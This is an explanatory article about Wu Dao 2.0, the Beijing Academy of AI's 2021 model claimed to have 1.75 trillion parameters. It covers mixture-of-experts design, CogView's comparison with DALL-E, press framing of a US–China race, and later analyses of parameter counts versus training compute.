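# Wu Dao 2.0: the Beijing model announced as the world's largest in June 2021

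## What the Beijing Academy announced in June 2021

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit laboratory, presented Wu Dao 2.0, an artificial-intelligence system for text and images, at its annual conference on 1 June 2021. BAAI said the system had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, then the best-known language model, and called it the largest model in the world. The Chinese name, 悟道, means something like "enlightenment". No paper ever described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, though its makers published papers on several smaller Wu Dao models.

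### Parameters, dense models and mixtures of experts

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A GPT-style language model starts with random values for these numbers and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Feng gave the usual rule of thumb in the South China Morning Post article *US-China tech war* that the more parameters a model has, the more sophisticated it is.

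In 2021 there was evidence for that rule. GPT-3, which the American laboratory OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 could do tasks after seeing a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covered eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) rose with size. The parameter count was also easy to print in a headline, and He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *FastMoE* that the largest models had grown 500-fold in two years.

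GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. Ten times the parameters therefore cost roughly ten times the arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts model breaks that link. Some of its layers hold many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router decides which of them will handle each token. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the procedure. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router computes a score hᵢ(x) for each of the N experts and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

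pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

It then keeps the k experts with the highest shares. Only those k experts process the token, and the layer's output is the sum of their results, each weighted by its share. An engineer can therefore add experts, and with them parameters, while hardly changing the amount of arithmetic per token.

Fedus and his co-authors, all at Google, set k to one. Their largest Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, five months before BAAI's announcement, had 2,048 experts and 1.6 trillion parameters, and it took the size record. Yet it needed only about a seventh as much computation per passage of text as T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion parameters. The same paper included a Switch model with 395 billion parameters that used about ten times as much computation on each token as the record-holder. The smaller model scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension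 test, with 89.6 against 87.7.

### The academy and the first Wu Dao

BAAI was founded on 14 November 2018. Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial* (2018) records that the science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the founding and that Huang, a computer scientist at the university, took charge. The city's science commission and the Haidian district government set up the academy with the science ministry's support, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). The academy was the main means of carrying out a Beijing plan for artificial intelligence called Zhiyuan, which is also the academy's Chinese name.

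By 2021 BAAI had about a hundred researchers, many of them from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its board included people from Baidu, Xiaomi and the computer-vision company Megvii. In a report from the launch, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*, Du (2021) noted that senior figures at BAAI could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Du distinguished the two by their funding, since OpenAI's was private while BAAI relied heavily on the ministry and the city.

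Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's vice-director for academic matters, led the Wu Dao project. He later told the podcaster Craig Smith, in an interview transcribed as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), that he had wanted since 2018 to train a model on all the world's data. He said work officially began in late September or early October 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared. According to Tang, the first stage was to follow GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and doing better would come later.

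The first results were four models, together called Wu Dao 1.0, which Synced (2021), a technology news site, described in March 2021. Wen Yuan was a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, and BAAI rated it comparable to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese-language tasks. Wen Lan, with 1 billion parameters, matched images with text and was trained on 50 million image-text pairs. Wen Hui, the largest at 11.3 billion parameters, wrote classical Chinese poetry and could also draw pictures after some further training. Wen Su predicted the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and BAAI did not give its size.

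Some sources date version 1.0 to January 2021 and others to March. BAAI introduced a first Wen Hui model by itself in January and presented the full set of four models in March, on the 20th according to SegmentFault, a Chinese site for software developers.

The three published sizes add up to about 15 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's count. Ten weeks later, the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters.

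### The claims of 1 June

The mixture-of-experts design made such a jump possible. Until then, the only software able to train these models at scale depended on Google's own chips. Jiaao He and colleagues at Tsinghua and BAAI wrote an open-source replacement called FastMoE that ran on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and worked with PyTorch, the framework most researchers already used. Two lines of code were enough to convert an existing model. BAAI credited a newer version of FastMoE with making the trillion-parameter model possible. The published scaling test was small by comparison, using at most eight GPUs. Going from two GPUs to eight multiplied throughput by 2.5.

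Du reported that BAAI had used China's supercomputing clusters, with help from team members who had worked on the national supercomputing projects. Tang confirmed to Smith that the machine was a Sunway, part of a Chinese line of supercomputers. Models with 10 billion or 100 billion parameters had been trained on normal equipment.

BAAI said the system handled Chinese text, English text and images, and had learned from 4.9 terabytes of data. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0* breaks this down into 1.2 terabytes of English text from the Pile, a public collection, 1.2 terabytes of Chinese text from BAAI's own WuDaoCorpora, and 2.5 terabytes of Chinese image data. Tang gave Smith a different split of the same total, with about 1.5 terabytes of Chinese, 1.4 of English and 2 of images. The total was a small part of what BAAI said it had gathered, since the academy put the second edition of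 its corpus at 3 terabytes of text and 90 of mixed text and images.

At the conference, the staff showed Wu Dao writing poems and couplets in traditional styles, answering questions, captioning pictures and generating pictures from descriptions. They also introduced Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" with a female avatar, who appeared in a video presenting her music, poetry and painting. BAAI had developed her with Zhipu AI, a start-up from Tang's group, and XiaoIce, a chatbot company spun out of Microsoft. She was nominally enrolled in Tang's department at Tsinghua. AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) reported Tang's prediction that if she began at the level of a six-year-old, she would reach that of a twelve-year-old within a year, though no one specified a test for this.

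The academy also announced 22 partners, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the video platform Kuaishou. Researchers and companies could apply to use the model for free. BAAI planned a platform for 2022 that would let customers use its models over the internet, much as OpenAI already did with GPT-3.

Tang said the aim was to make machines think like humans and reach cognitive abilities beyond the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. He wanted to do this by combining learning from data with stores of organised knowledge. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reports that Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman and a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, compared a large model to a power plant that turns data into intelligence.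 He expected something like an electricity grid to deliver that intelligence to every application. He also said that large models combined with large computing power were a feasible route to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do most of what a human mind can do. Huang, still the academy's head, told the conference that however many models there were, only the few biggest and best would end up in commercial use.

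### Nine benchmark results

The other main claim was that Wu Dao 2.0 had matched or beaten the best published results on nine benchmarks. Analytics India Magazine listed the benchmarks and the rival for each but did not say which component model had earned which result. Du's report credits the wins to "sub-models" and names CogView for one of them. The descriptions of the component models allow a reasonable guess about which ones earned the rest.

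| Benchmark and task | Rival named by BAAI | Component model |
|---|---|---|
| MS COCO, making images from captions | DALL-E (OpenAI) | CogView |
| LAMBADA, supplying the last word of a passage | Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | GLM 2.0, part of Wen Hui (probable) |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding from a few examples | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Wen Hui with P-tuning (probable) |
| LAMA, recalling facts | AutoPrompt | Wen Hui with P-tuning (probable) |
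| MS COCO, matching English captions and images | CLIP (OpenAI), ALIGN (Google) | Wen Lan (likely) |
| MS COCO, the same in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan (likely) |
| Multi30K, matching captions and images in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan (likely) |
| ImageNet, classifying photographs without labelled examples | CLIP | Wen Lan (likely) |
| UC Merced Land-Use, classifying aerial photographs likewise | CLIP | Wen Lan (likely) |

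GLM 2.0 is the best supported of the guesses. SegmentFault describes it as a 10-billion-parameter model that matched or beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, the rival BAAI named for LAMBADA. P-tuning adapts an already trained model to a task by training a short string of input numbers, which replaces a prompt in words. In March, Synced had credited it with record results on extracting knowledge and on SuperGLUE with few examples.

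It is less certain which model produced the five image-matching results. Wen Lan is the obvious candidate because, like CLIP and ALIGN, it places sentences and pictures in a common space where a caption lies near the image it fits. But Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* says Wen Lan was trained on 650 million image-text pairs in Chinese, which does not explain how it came to lead on English captions.

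Only one of the nine results compared Wu Dao with GPT-3, although every report compared the two models' sizes. When Smith asked how their abilities compared, Tang said his team had not tested Wu Dao against GPT-3, because it could not get access to OpenAI's model. The SuperGLUE claim therefore presumably relies on scores OpenAI had published.

### CogView against DALL-E

The claim about CogView is easier to check than those about the other components, because Ding, Yang and colleagues (*CogView*, 2021) published the method, scores and code. The team came from Tsinghua, BAAI and Alibaba's research arm. The model is dense and has 4 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth of the headline figure and roughly a third of DALL-E's size.

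CogView treats a picture as a kind of text. A separate network, the image tokenizer, compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each described by a list of 256 numbers. It replaces each list with the closest entry in a codebook of 8,192 standard ones, which turns the picture into a string of 1,024 tokens, each the number of a codebook entry. The main model reads captions followed by image tokens and learns to predict each token from those before it, as GPT-3 does with words. To make a new picture, a user supplies a caption, the model continues it with 1,024 image tokens, and a decoder turns these back into pixels. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict the caption, it produced images unrelated to the words.

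The team collected 30 million image-text pairs. About half of the captions were originally in English, and the researchers used software to translate them into Chinese. Training ran on 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips for 144,000 steps of 6.7 million tokens each, or about 960 billion tokens in total. The paper's discussion gives the total as 96 billion, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

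The hardest part was keeping the training run from failing. To save memory, large models do most of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format that cannot hold very large numbers, and a standard model of this size overflowed within 1,000 steps. Ding and colleagues fixed this by rescaling values just before the operations where overflow occurred, and by adding an extra normalising step at the end of each block, which stops large values from building up from layer to layer.

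For the comparison with DALL-E, the team used captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and a measure called Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts the generated and real pictures into lists of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are. A lower score is better. Following OpenAI's practice, the team also computed FID after blurring both sets of pictures by increasing amounts, which removes fine texture and leaves the larger shapes.

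| Blur radius | CogView | DALL-E | DM-GAN (older method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 27.1 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 19.4 | 28.0 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 83.5 | 119.0 |
| 8 | 23.6 | 85.0 | 112.3 |

On unblurred images, CogView and DALL-E perform about the same, and DM-GAN, a smaller and older kind of generator, does slightly better than both. CogView has a large lead only on blurred images. The paper's abstract limits the claim to "blurred MS COCO", but the launch coverage left out that qualification.

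The comparison also calls for care because the researchers read DALL-E's scores from charts in OpenAI's paper, and because the two systems selected pictures differently. CogView made 60 pictures per caption and kept the one from which it could best predict the caption, while DALL-E made 512 and used CLIP to choose. Ding and colleagues could only guess that CogView, the smaller model, had done better because its training was steadier and longer, its selection method suited FID, and DALL-E had learned from many cartoons and rendered images, which look unlike the photographs in MS COCO.

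CogView's developers put more trust in human judges. Fifty-nine people compared five pictures for each of 50 captions: one from CogView, one from each of three older systems, and a real photograph that the tokenizer had encoded and decoded. The judges picked CogView's picture as the best 37 per cent of the time and the real photograph 60 per cent, leaving about 3 per cent for the three older systems combined. DALL-E was not included because OpenAI had not released it.

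## How the announcement was read as a sign of a US–China race

The South China Morning Post ran its report on Wu Dao 2.0 under the label "tech war". Feng called the model the world's most sophisticated for language and wrote that it surpassed those of Google and OpenAI, citing a parameter count slightly higher than that of Google's Switch Transformer. Feng was more guarded about the overall contest, writing that China was spending heavily to close a gap with the United States, which kept an edge because it dominated semiconductors.

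Other outlets were less careful. The Lifeboat Foundation's *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist than OpenAI* (2021), a news item based on the Post's report, gave the plainest version of the reasoning. It said that the American models did similar things with fewer parameters, "which means WuDao 2.0 is likely better at those tasks". TechRadar made the same comparison in the title of its article, *China outstrips GPT-3 with even more ambitious AI language model*. Forbes wrote of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China", a phrase that Ding and Xiao (2023) later quoted as an example of the hype in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. Reason's *Amazing New Chinese A.I.-Powered Language Model Wu Dao 2.0 Unveiled* carried the subheading "It's ten times more powerful than the current U.S. effort", which treated a ratio of sizes as a ratio of abilities.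 Reason also thought the model might pass the Turing test, based on Tang's statement that he was aiming beyond it.

Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* gave more technical detail but reported no outside test. It described a system "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more", and supported this with the model's size and BAAI's conference demonstrations. Du, reporting from the launch, had credited protein structure prediction to Wen Su, one of the component models. Engadget presented it as an ability of Wu Dao itself, and Reason repeated it in that form.

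Du had also warned that numbers "don't tell a full story", and did not say whether there was a race, only that senior people at the laboratory believed there was one. Du also considered big numbers useful because they attract attention, which helps a laboratory with hiring and business.

The clearest warning came on 3 June in The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021). The article reported that details of the training, the data and the practical uses "remain scarce", and that nobody could yet compare the system directly with GPT-3. The writer doubted that making models bigger would lead to artificial general intelligence, but still assumed that with so many parameters Wu Dao "surely produces some incredibly convincing outputs".

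The number of articles made the evidence look stronger than it was, because their information ultimately came from BAAI's own presentation. The Next Web relied on Engadget, and Reason relied on the South China Morning Post and VentureBeat, a technology news site that had itself drawn on Engadget.

### Model diffusion

VentureBeat reported that Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, saw Wu Dao 2.0 as the latest case of "model diffusion", in which many states and companies build their own GPT-3-style systems. Sberbank in Russia and LightOn in France were training smaller ones, and Naver in South Korea was investing in a model called HyperCLOVA. Clark explained the trend partly in cultural terms, saying that countries care about how a model represents them because it reflects and magnifies the data it learned from.

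On this account, a Chinese laboratory could want a large model trained on Chinese text without wanting to beat the United States. That fits much of what BAAI showed, including the classical poetry and the Chinese image captions, but it doesn't explain why the academy emphasized a world record. The two readings are compatible, since a country can want a model in its own language and also want the best one.

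VentureBeat's Kyle Wiggers reported Clark's view and then gave a bleaker one, calling American superiority in AI "an increasingly dim prospect". The article ended with the work needed before the United States could "close the AI gap with other world superpowers". It supported this view mostly by listing budgets and plans. France had announced a €1.5 billion programme, and South Korea one worth 2.2 trillion won, or about $1.95 billion. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wanted the United States to double its AI research budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

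None of these figures put China ahead of the United States. Wiggers predicted only that China would overtake the European Union within several years. The White House planned to spend $2 billion a year on non-defence AI by 2022. The Beijing government had given BAAI 340 million yuan, about $53 million, in 2018 and 2019. One institute's budget is a poor measure of China's total spending, but it gave little reason to think that BAAI had outspent its American rivals.

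### The European reaction

A Politico Europe article called Wu Dao 2.0 the model "making the West sweat". The passages that Reason quoted describe hopes for an assistant that could help people with chores such as applying for a driving licence. They also describe critics' fears that governments or others could use language models to search social media for critical comments, or to produce disinformation and propaganda. These fears concern how people might use such models, so they also apply to GPT-3 and would hold whichever country had the better model.

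European industry had a different worry, about dependence. On 30 June 2021 KI Bundesverband (2021), the German AI association, presented a campaign called Large European AI Models, or LEAM. Its president, Jörg Bienert, said American and Chinese players dominated the field and feared that their models would soon replace other AI products, leaving Europe reliant on them. The association called for

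- large training datasets that complied with European data-protection law;
- continued support for European research;
- a very large European computing facility;
- an organisation to keep improving the models;
- open-source models with free access;
- methods and benchmarks for checking models against European values.

The association returned to the subject in October, during German parties' exploratory talks on a new government. In KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021), Bienert said American and "above all Chinese" suppliers had no interest in European values, languages or ideas of data protection. Neither statement named Wu Dao, and both treated the United States as part of the problem.

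LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), a feasibility study that the German economics ministry commissioned, called Wu Dao 2 the first great Chinese breakthrough in large models. LEAM cited BAAI's state funding and its ties with universities and companies, but gave no test result for the model in that passage, more than a year and a half after the launch.

LEAM wrote that the United States had made more of the important advances than China. All the pioneering models came from those two countries, while laboratories elsewhere mostly copied the GPT design, sometimes with small changes and added languages. The few European models that went further arrived 15 to 24 months after GPT-3. German companies therefore depended on American and Chinese systems, and LEAM proposed a dedicated AI supercomputing centre in Germany to remedy this. Wu Dao was a convenient example for a campaign seeking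 public support, but the case for the centre would have been much the same without it.

### Race language in China

Some of the language of national competition came from China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, introduced the model as the "latest signal of China's ambition to become a global leader in AI". Ding and Xiao, two political scientists, studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and how they were discussed in the press and on social media. They found that people often tied the models to China's national standing. Baidu and Huawei advertised their use of Chinese chips and software. Official publicity stressed victories over Western systems, and Ding and Xiao cited BAAI's list of nine benchmark results as one example.

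OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China. In an official video from 2021, a BAAI expert warned that if language models became an important strategic resource, such restrictions could be a form of "technological blockade". The expert, whom Ding and Xiao do not name, also compared the development of large models to "an arms race in AI", and added that BAAI, as a leader in the field, had a "duty" to release language models "under China's discourse leadership".

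The worry about access had a real basis. Tang's team could not get access to GPT-3 even to test Wu Dao against it, and a laboratory in that position has reason to build its own model whether or not it wants to win a race. "Arms race" is a stronger claim, though it was one man's phrase in one video. Tang told Craig Smith that the science was for the whole world. BAAI's conduct gives some support to both views, since it released FastMoE as open-source software but also built its launch around taking a record from Google.

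### The argument that the West overrated Chinese AI

By January 2022 some Western coverage had become more sceptical about China, though not yet about Wu Dao. The Economist wrote in *Can China create a world-beating AI industry?* that the model "spooks Western governments", which worried about surveillance and warfare, but it named none of them. It accepted that Wu Dao was "a huge improvement on GPT-3". In support, it cited the parameter count and a challenge on BAAI's website, where visitors tried to tell the model's verse from that of 8th-century poets. Anecdotal evidence suggested that most failed.

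The Economist judged that China almost certainly lagged behind the United States in investment and leading research. In 2020, privately held Chinese AI firms received less than half as much investment as American ones. About a third of the world's top AI talent came from China, but only a tenth worked there. American restrictions also made it hard for China to buy advanced chips. The Economist saw Wu Dao as an improvement to an existing technology, not a breakthrough.

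Ding and Xiao replied more fully in June 2023 in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article written with Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. A month earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought this fear came from an inflated view of Chinese AI, and Wu Dao 2.0 was their first example. They wrote that more parameters do not by themselves make a better system, especially without matching increases in data and computing power. They compared the episode with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

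Most of the evidence Toner and her co-authors gave was about Chinese AI in general rather than Wu Dao. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They counted 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese-made chips. Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. Toner and her co-authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did. Chinese developers already faced stricter rules than American ones, including censorship. One Chinese chief executive joked that language models in China could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989 and the Tiananmen Square protests.

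In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from the same month, Ding said that Western observers overestimated each new Chinese model as it appeared. He attributed this partly to China's 2017 national AI plan, which many took as proof that China already led. He said Wu Dao 2.0 had seemed a symbol of Chinese strength, "and now nobody talks about" it.

Ding also thought that race talk put too much weight on who invents something first. In his view, a country gains economic power from a technology by spreading it through its businesses, which takes many ordinary engineers. As a rough measure of this, he had told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China.

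Estimates of China's lag vary more than the confident tone of the Foreign Affairs article suggests. In the interview, Ding put the lag at one and a half to two years, based on how long Chinese laboratories took to match GPT-3 on benchmarks. In April he and Xiao had written that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones. Wu Dao 2.0 is weak evidence that China was either behind or ahead, because outsiders could not test it. The evidence on chips is stronger, but it describes Chinese AI in 2023. The claim that Chinese laboratories would keep following Western ones was a forecast.

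### What an outsider could infer in June 2021

BAAI's intent was the easiest thing to establish, because its leaders had publicly stated their ambitions and their rivalry with OpenAI. It was also clear that the academy had public money. The Beijing government had funded it from the start, and an official had promised in 2019 to continue. But an outsider could not tell from this what Wu Dao 2.0 had cost, or how much China was spending on such models overall.

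The announcement supported a narrower conclusion about computing power than most reporters drew. BAAI had access to national supercomputers, and anyone could inspect FastMoE. If BAAI's account was true, its engineers could also spread a model of more than a trillion parameters across a very large machine, which is a real achievement. But reporters did not know how long the training had run or on how many processors, and they could not work out either from the parameter count. They also could not judge the model's quality from that count, as the reading-test scores in Google's Switch Transformer paper had shown in January.

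The best evidence of ability available that June was CogView, which had roughly matched DALL-E less than five months after OpenAI presented it. The comparison had flaws and covered only one task, but it gave some reason to think that a Chinese team could follow an American advance quickly. Engadget, The Next Web and VentureBeat did not mention CogView.

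## What had been built, and what the parameter count showed

The developers of several Wu Dao models, including CogView, published papers about them. Ding and Xiao reviewed those papers in April 2023 and concluded that Wu Dao 2.0 had been "overhyped", partly because it was a series of separate models rather than the single system that press reports had implied.

The series included Wen Yuan 2.0, a language model released on 24 June 2021 in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion. Wen Lan 2.0, a model for images and text, had 5.3 billion parameters and did not come out until October. M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua, was a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion. The largest of these documented models had about a ninth of the parameters announced for Wu Dao 2.0. Ding and Xiao also doubted some of the benchmark comparisons with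 GPT-3, because the Wu Dao and GPT-3 teams may have worded their prompts differently.

Tsinghua University links the 1.75-trillion-parameter model to the Wen Hui branch of the project but does not give its number of layers or experts, or how long it was trained. Tang's technical talks did not supply these details either, judging by the abstract for "WuDao: Pretrain the World", a talk he was to give in August 2021. 哈工大SCIR's *精彩抢先看* (2021) reproduces the conference programme containing the abstract. Tang's main example was GLM, a method that hides stretches of text and trains a model to fill them in. The only result he cited was that GLM outperformed BERT, an older Google language model, on SuperGLUE.

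### What Tang said about the largest model

In an interview with Craig Smith, published as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)*, Tang said BAAI did not offer the largest model over the internet because hosting it was too expensive. Partner companies instead took copies away on hard disks. BAAI had also published more than 20 smaller models that the public could use.

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but is still expensive to run, because the computer must hold every expert in memory in case the router chooses it for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, 1.75 trillion parameters take up 3.5 terabytes, which would fill about 110 of Nvidia's 32-gigabyte V100 chips.

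Tang also said that in June the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, but that it had not reached convergence, the point at which a model's error has nearly stopped falling. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. A run like that tests the machine and the software but need not produce a useful model.

It is unclear whether the 1.75-trillion-parameter model had converged. When Smith asked if it was still training, Tang replied by describing plans for a future system that would learn continuously.

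### How FastMoE turns processors into parameters

FastMoE, BAAI's open-source training software, helps explain how a parameter count could grow a hundredfold in a few months. It places different experts on different processors. For each batch of text, the processors count how many tokens the router has assigned to each expert and exchange the counts, so that each processor can reserve enough memory. They then send each token to the processors holding its experts, which send back the results. Twice as many processors can hold twice as many experts, so the parameter count mostly reflects the number of processors available.

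The extra parameters do help. Jiaao He and colleagues trained two 12-layer GPT-style models for 70 hours on eight GPUs. One was dense, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with 96 experts per layer, two of which it used for each token. Each expert was half as wide as the block it replaced, so both models did almost the same arithmetic per token. The dense model trained about three times as fast, partly because the mixture-of-experts model had to keep moving tokens between processors. The mixture-of-experts model still had the lower error after 70 hours.

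Tang told Smith that FastMoE was much faster than Google's equivalent, but he and his colleagues had compared its speed only with another PyTorch program, on a single GPU.

### BaGuaLu and active parameters

FastMoE was written for GPUs, but the largest Wu Dao model was trained on a Sunway supercomputer. The closest documented system is BaGuaLu, which researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab published in April 2022. Tang's slides cite it for the supercomputer training. BaGuaLu ran on the newest Sunway machine, which has 96,000 nodes and almost 40 million processor cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*.

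One version of BaGuaLu had 1.93 trillion parameters, close to Wu Dao 2.0's count, and its dimensions show where they sit. The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. An expert expands the list to 49,152 numbers and then shrinks it back to 4,096, which takes two grids of parameters:

2 × 4,096 × 49,152 ≈ 403 million parameters per expert

There are 400 experts in each of 12 layers:

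403 million × 400 × 12 ≈ 1.93 trillion parameters

Suppose that the router picks one expert per token, as in Google's Switch Transformer. In each layer the token then passes through a single expert and an attention block, the part that relates it to other tokens, which has about 67 million parameters. The active parameters, those the model uses on a given token, come to:

(403 million + 67 million) × 12 ≈ 5.6 billion

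That is 0.3 per cent of the total, and about 3 per cent of the 175 billion that GPT-3 uses. If the router picked two experts, as in the FastMoE test, the active count would be about 10.5 billion, still a small fraction of GPT-3's. BAAI never published the design of the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, which may have differed from this one, but any mixture-of-experts model of that size will have far more total parameters than active ones.

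BaGuaLu also shows that a model's total parameter count can have little to do with anything a user would notice. Its 174-trillion-parameter version had only three layers and about 2 billion active parameters. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese scientists had trained an AI model of this size. Ding and Xiao's text also describes a trained 174-trillion-parameter model, but their table of models lists BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion, "able to train up to 174T". The table gives no figure for how much training any version received.

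### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training, is a better measure of the effort behind a model. Each active parameter costs about six operations per token. Two of them go into making the prediction, and four into working out how to correct the parameters afterwards. So, roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Ding and Xiao cite 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, which is the same amount in another unit.

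Outsiders can only estimate Wu Dao 2.0's training compute using a hypothetical case. BAAI reported about 2.4 terabytes of text, or roughly 600 billion tokens at four bytes each. One pass through that text with 5.6 billion active parameters would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. Training on images, repeated passes or a different design would raise the figure, and stopping early would lower it.

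On 31 May 2021, the day before BAAI's announcement, Alibaba published M6-T, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters that had trained on 480 V100 GPUs. In October, *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described a successor with 10 trillion parameters, almost six times Wu Dao 2.0's count. It trained on 512 V100s for about ten days.

The Alibaba team reached that size by using 10,240 small experts in each of 48 layers. Each expert had about 20 million parameters. In the first stage of training, all the layers shared one set of parameters, so the model had only about 210 billion distinct ones. The team then gave each layer its own copy of the set and let the copies diverge. A training step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second. These times imply that the model had its full 10 trillion parameters for only about a quarter of the run's 15,000 steps.

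| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, dense | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| CogView | 4 billion, dense | 2.7 × 10²² | 1/12 |
| Wen Lan 2.0 | 5.3 billion | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 1/35 |
| M6-10T | 10 trillion, mixture of experts | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 1/57 |
| Largest Wu Dao 2.0 model | 1.75 trillion, mixture of experts | unpublished | unknown |

The figures for the three Chinese models with published compute come from Ding and Xiao. By these figures, CogView received about five times as much training compute as M6-10T, although M6-10T had 2,500 times as many parameters. The M6-10T figure is rough, and Ding and Xiao give the same one for M6-T, but the hardware limits how high the true figure could be. At Nvidia's peak rating of 125 trillion operations per second for the V100, 512 of them would perform 5.5 × 10²² operations in ten days, about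 a sixth of GPT-3's total.

Lin and colleagues presented their work on M6-10T as an advance in training efficiency. The model predicted text better than M6-T did after training on the same number of examples, but they left open whether it would do better on practical tasks.

### Size and data

Ding and Xiao criticized Wu Dao, but they still used parameter counts, including BaGuaLu's 14.5 trillion, as "a rough proxy for performance" when they judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. The proxy is reasonable for models of the same design whose training grows with their size, but it can fail even among dense models. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, having used about a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

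In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, measured how much the amount of data matters in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 dense models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that to make the best use of a given compute budget, a developer should scale model size and data in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should get twice as many tokens.

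DeepMind tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, against about 300 billion for Gopher according to *EfficientLLM* (2025). Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. It averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

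The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two, so the American and British laboratories had also made their models too large for their data. BAAI could not have known the rule in June 2021, nine months before its publication. The rule also does not apply directly to Wu Dao 2.0, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from dense models. It minimises error for a given training budget, which is a narrower purpose than people often assume. Developers now often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run once trained.

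### What additional experts contribute

Later research tested how much a model gains from having a trillion parameters that are mostly idle. In December 2021, Artetxe and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models, ranging from several hundred million parameters to over a trillion, in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021). The mixture-of-experts models needed a quarter to a half as much compute to match dense ones, but this advantage shrank as the models grew. The largest, with 1.1 trillion parameters, outperformed a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters that used the same compute.

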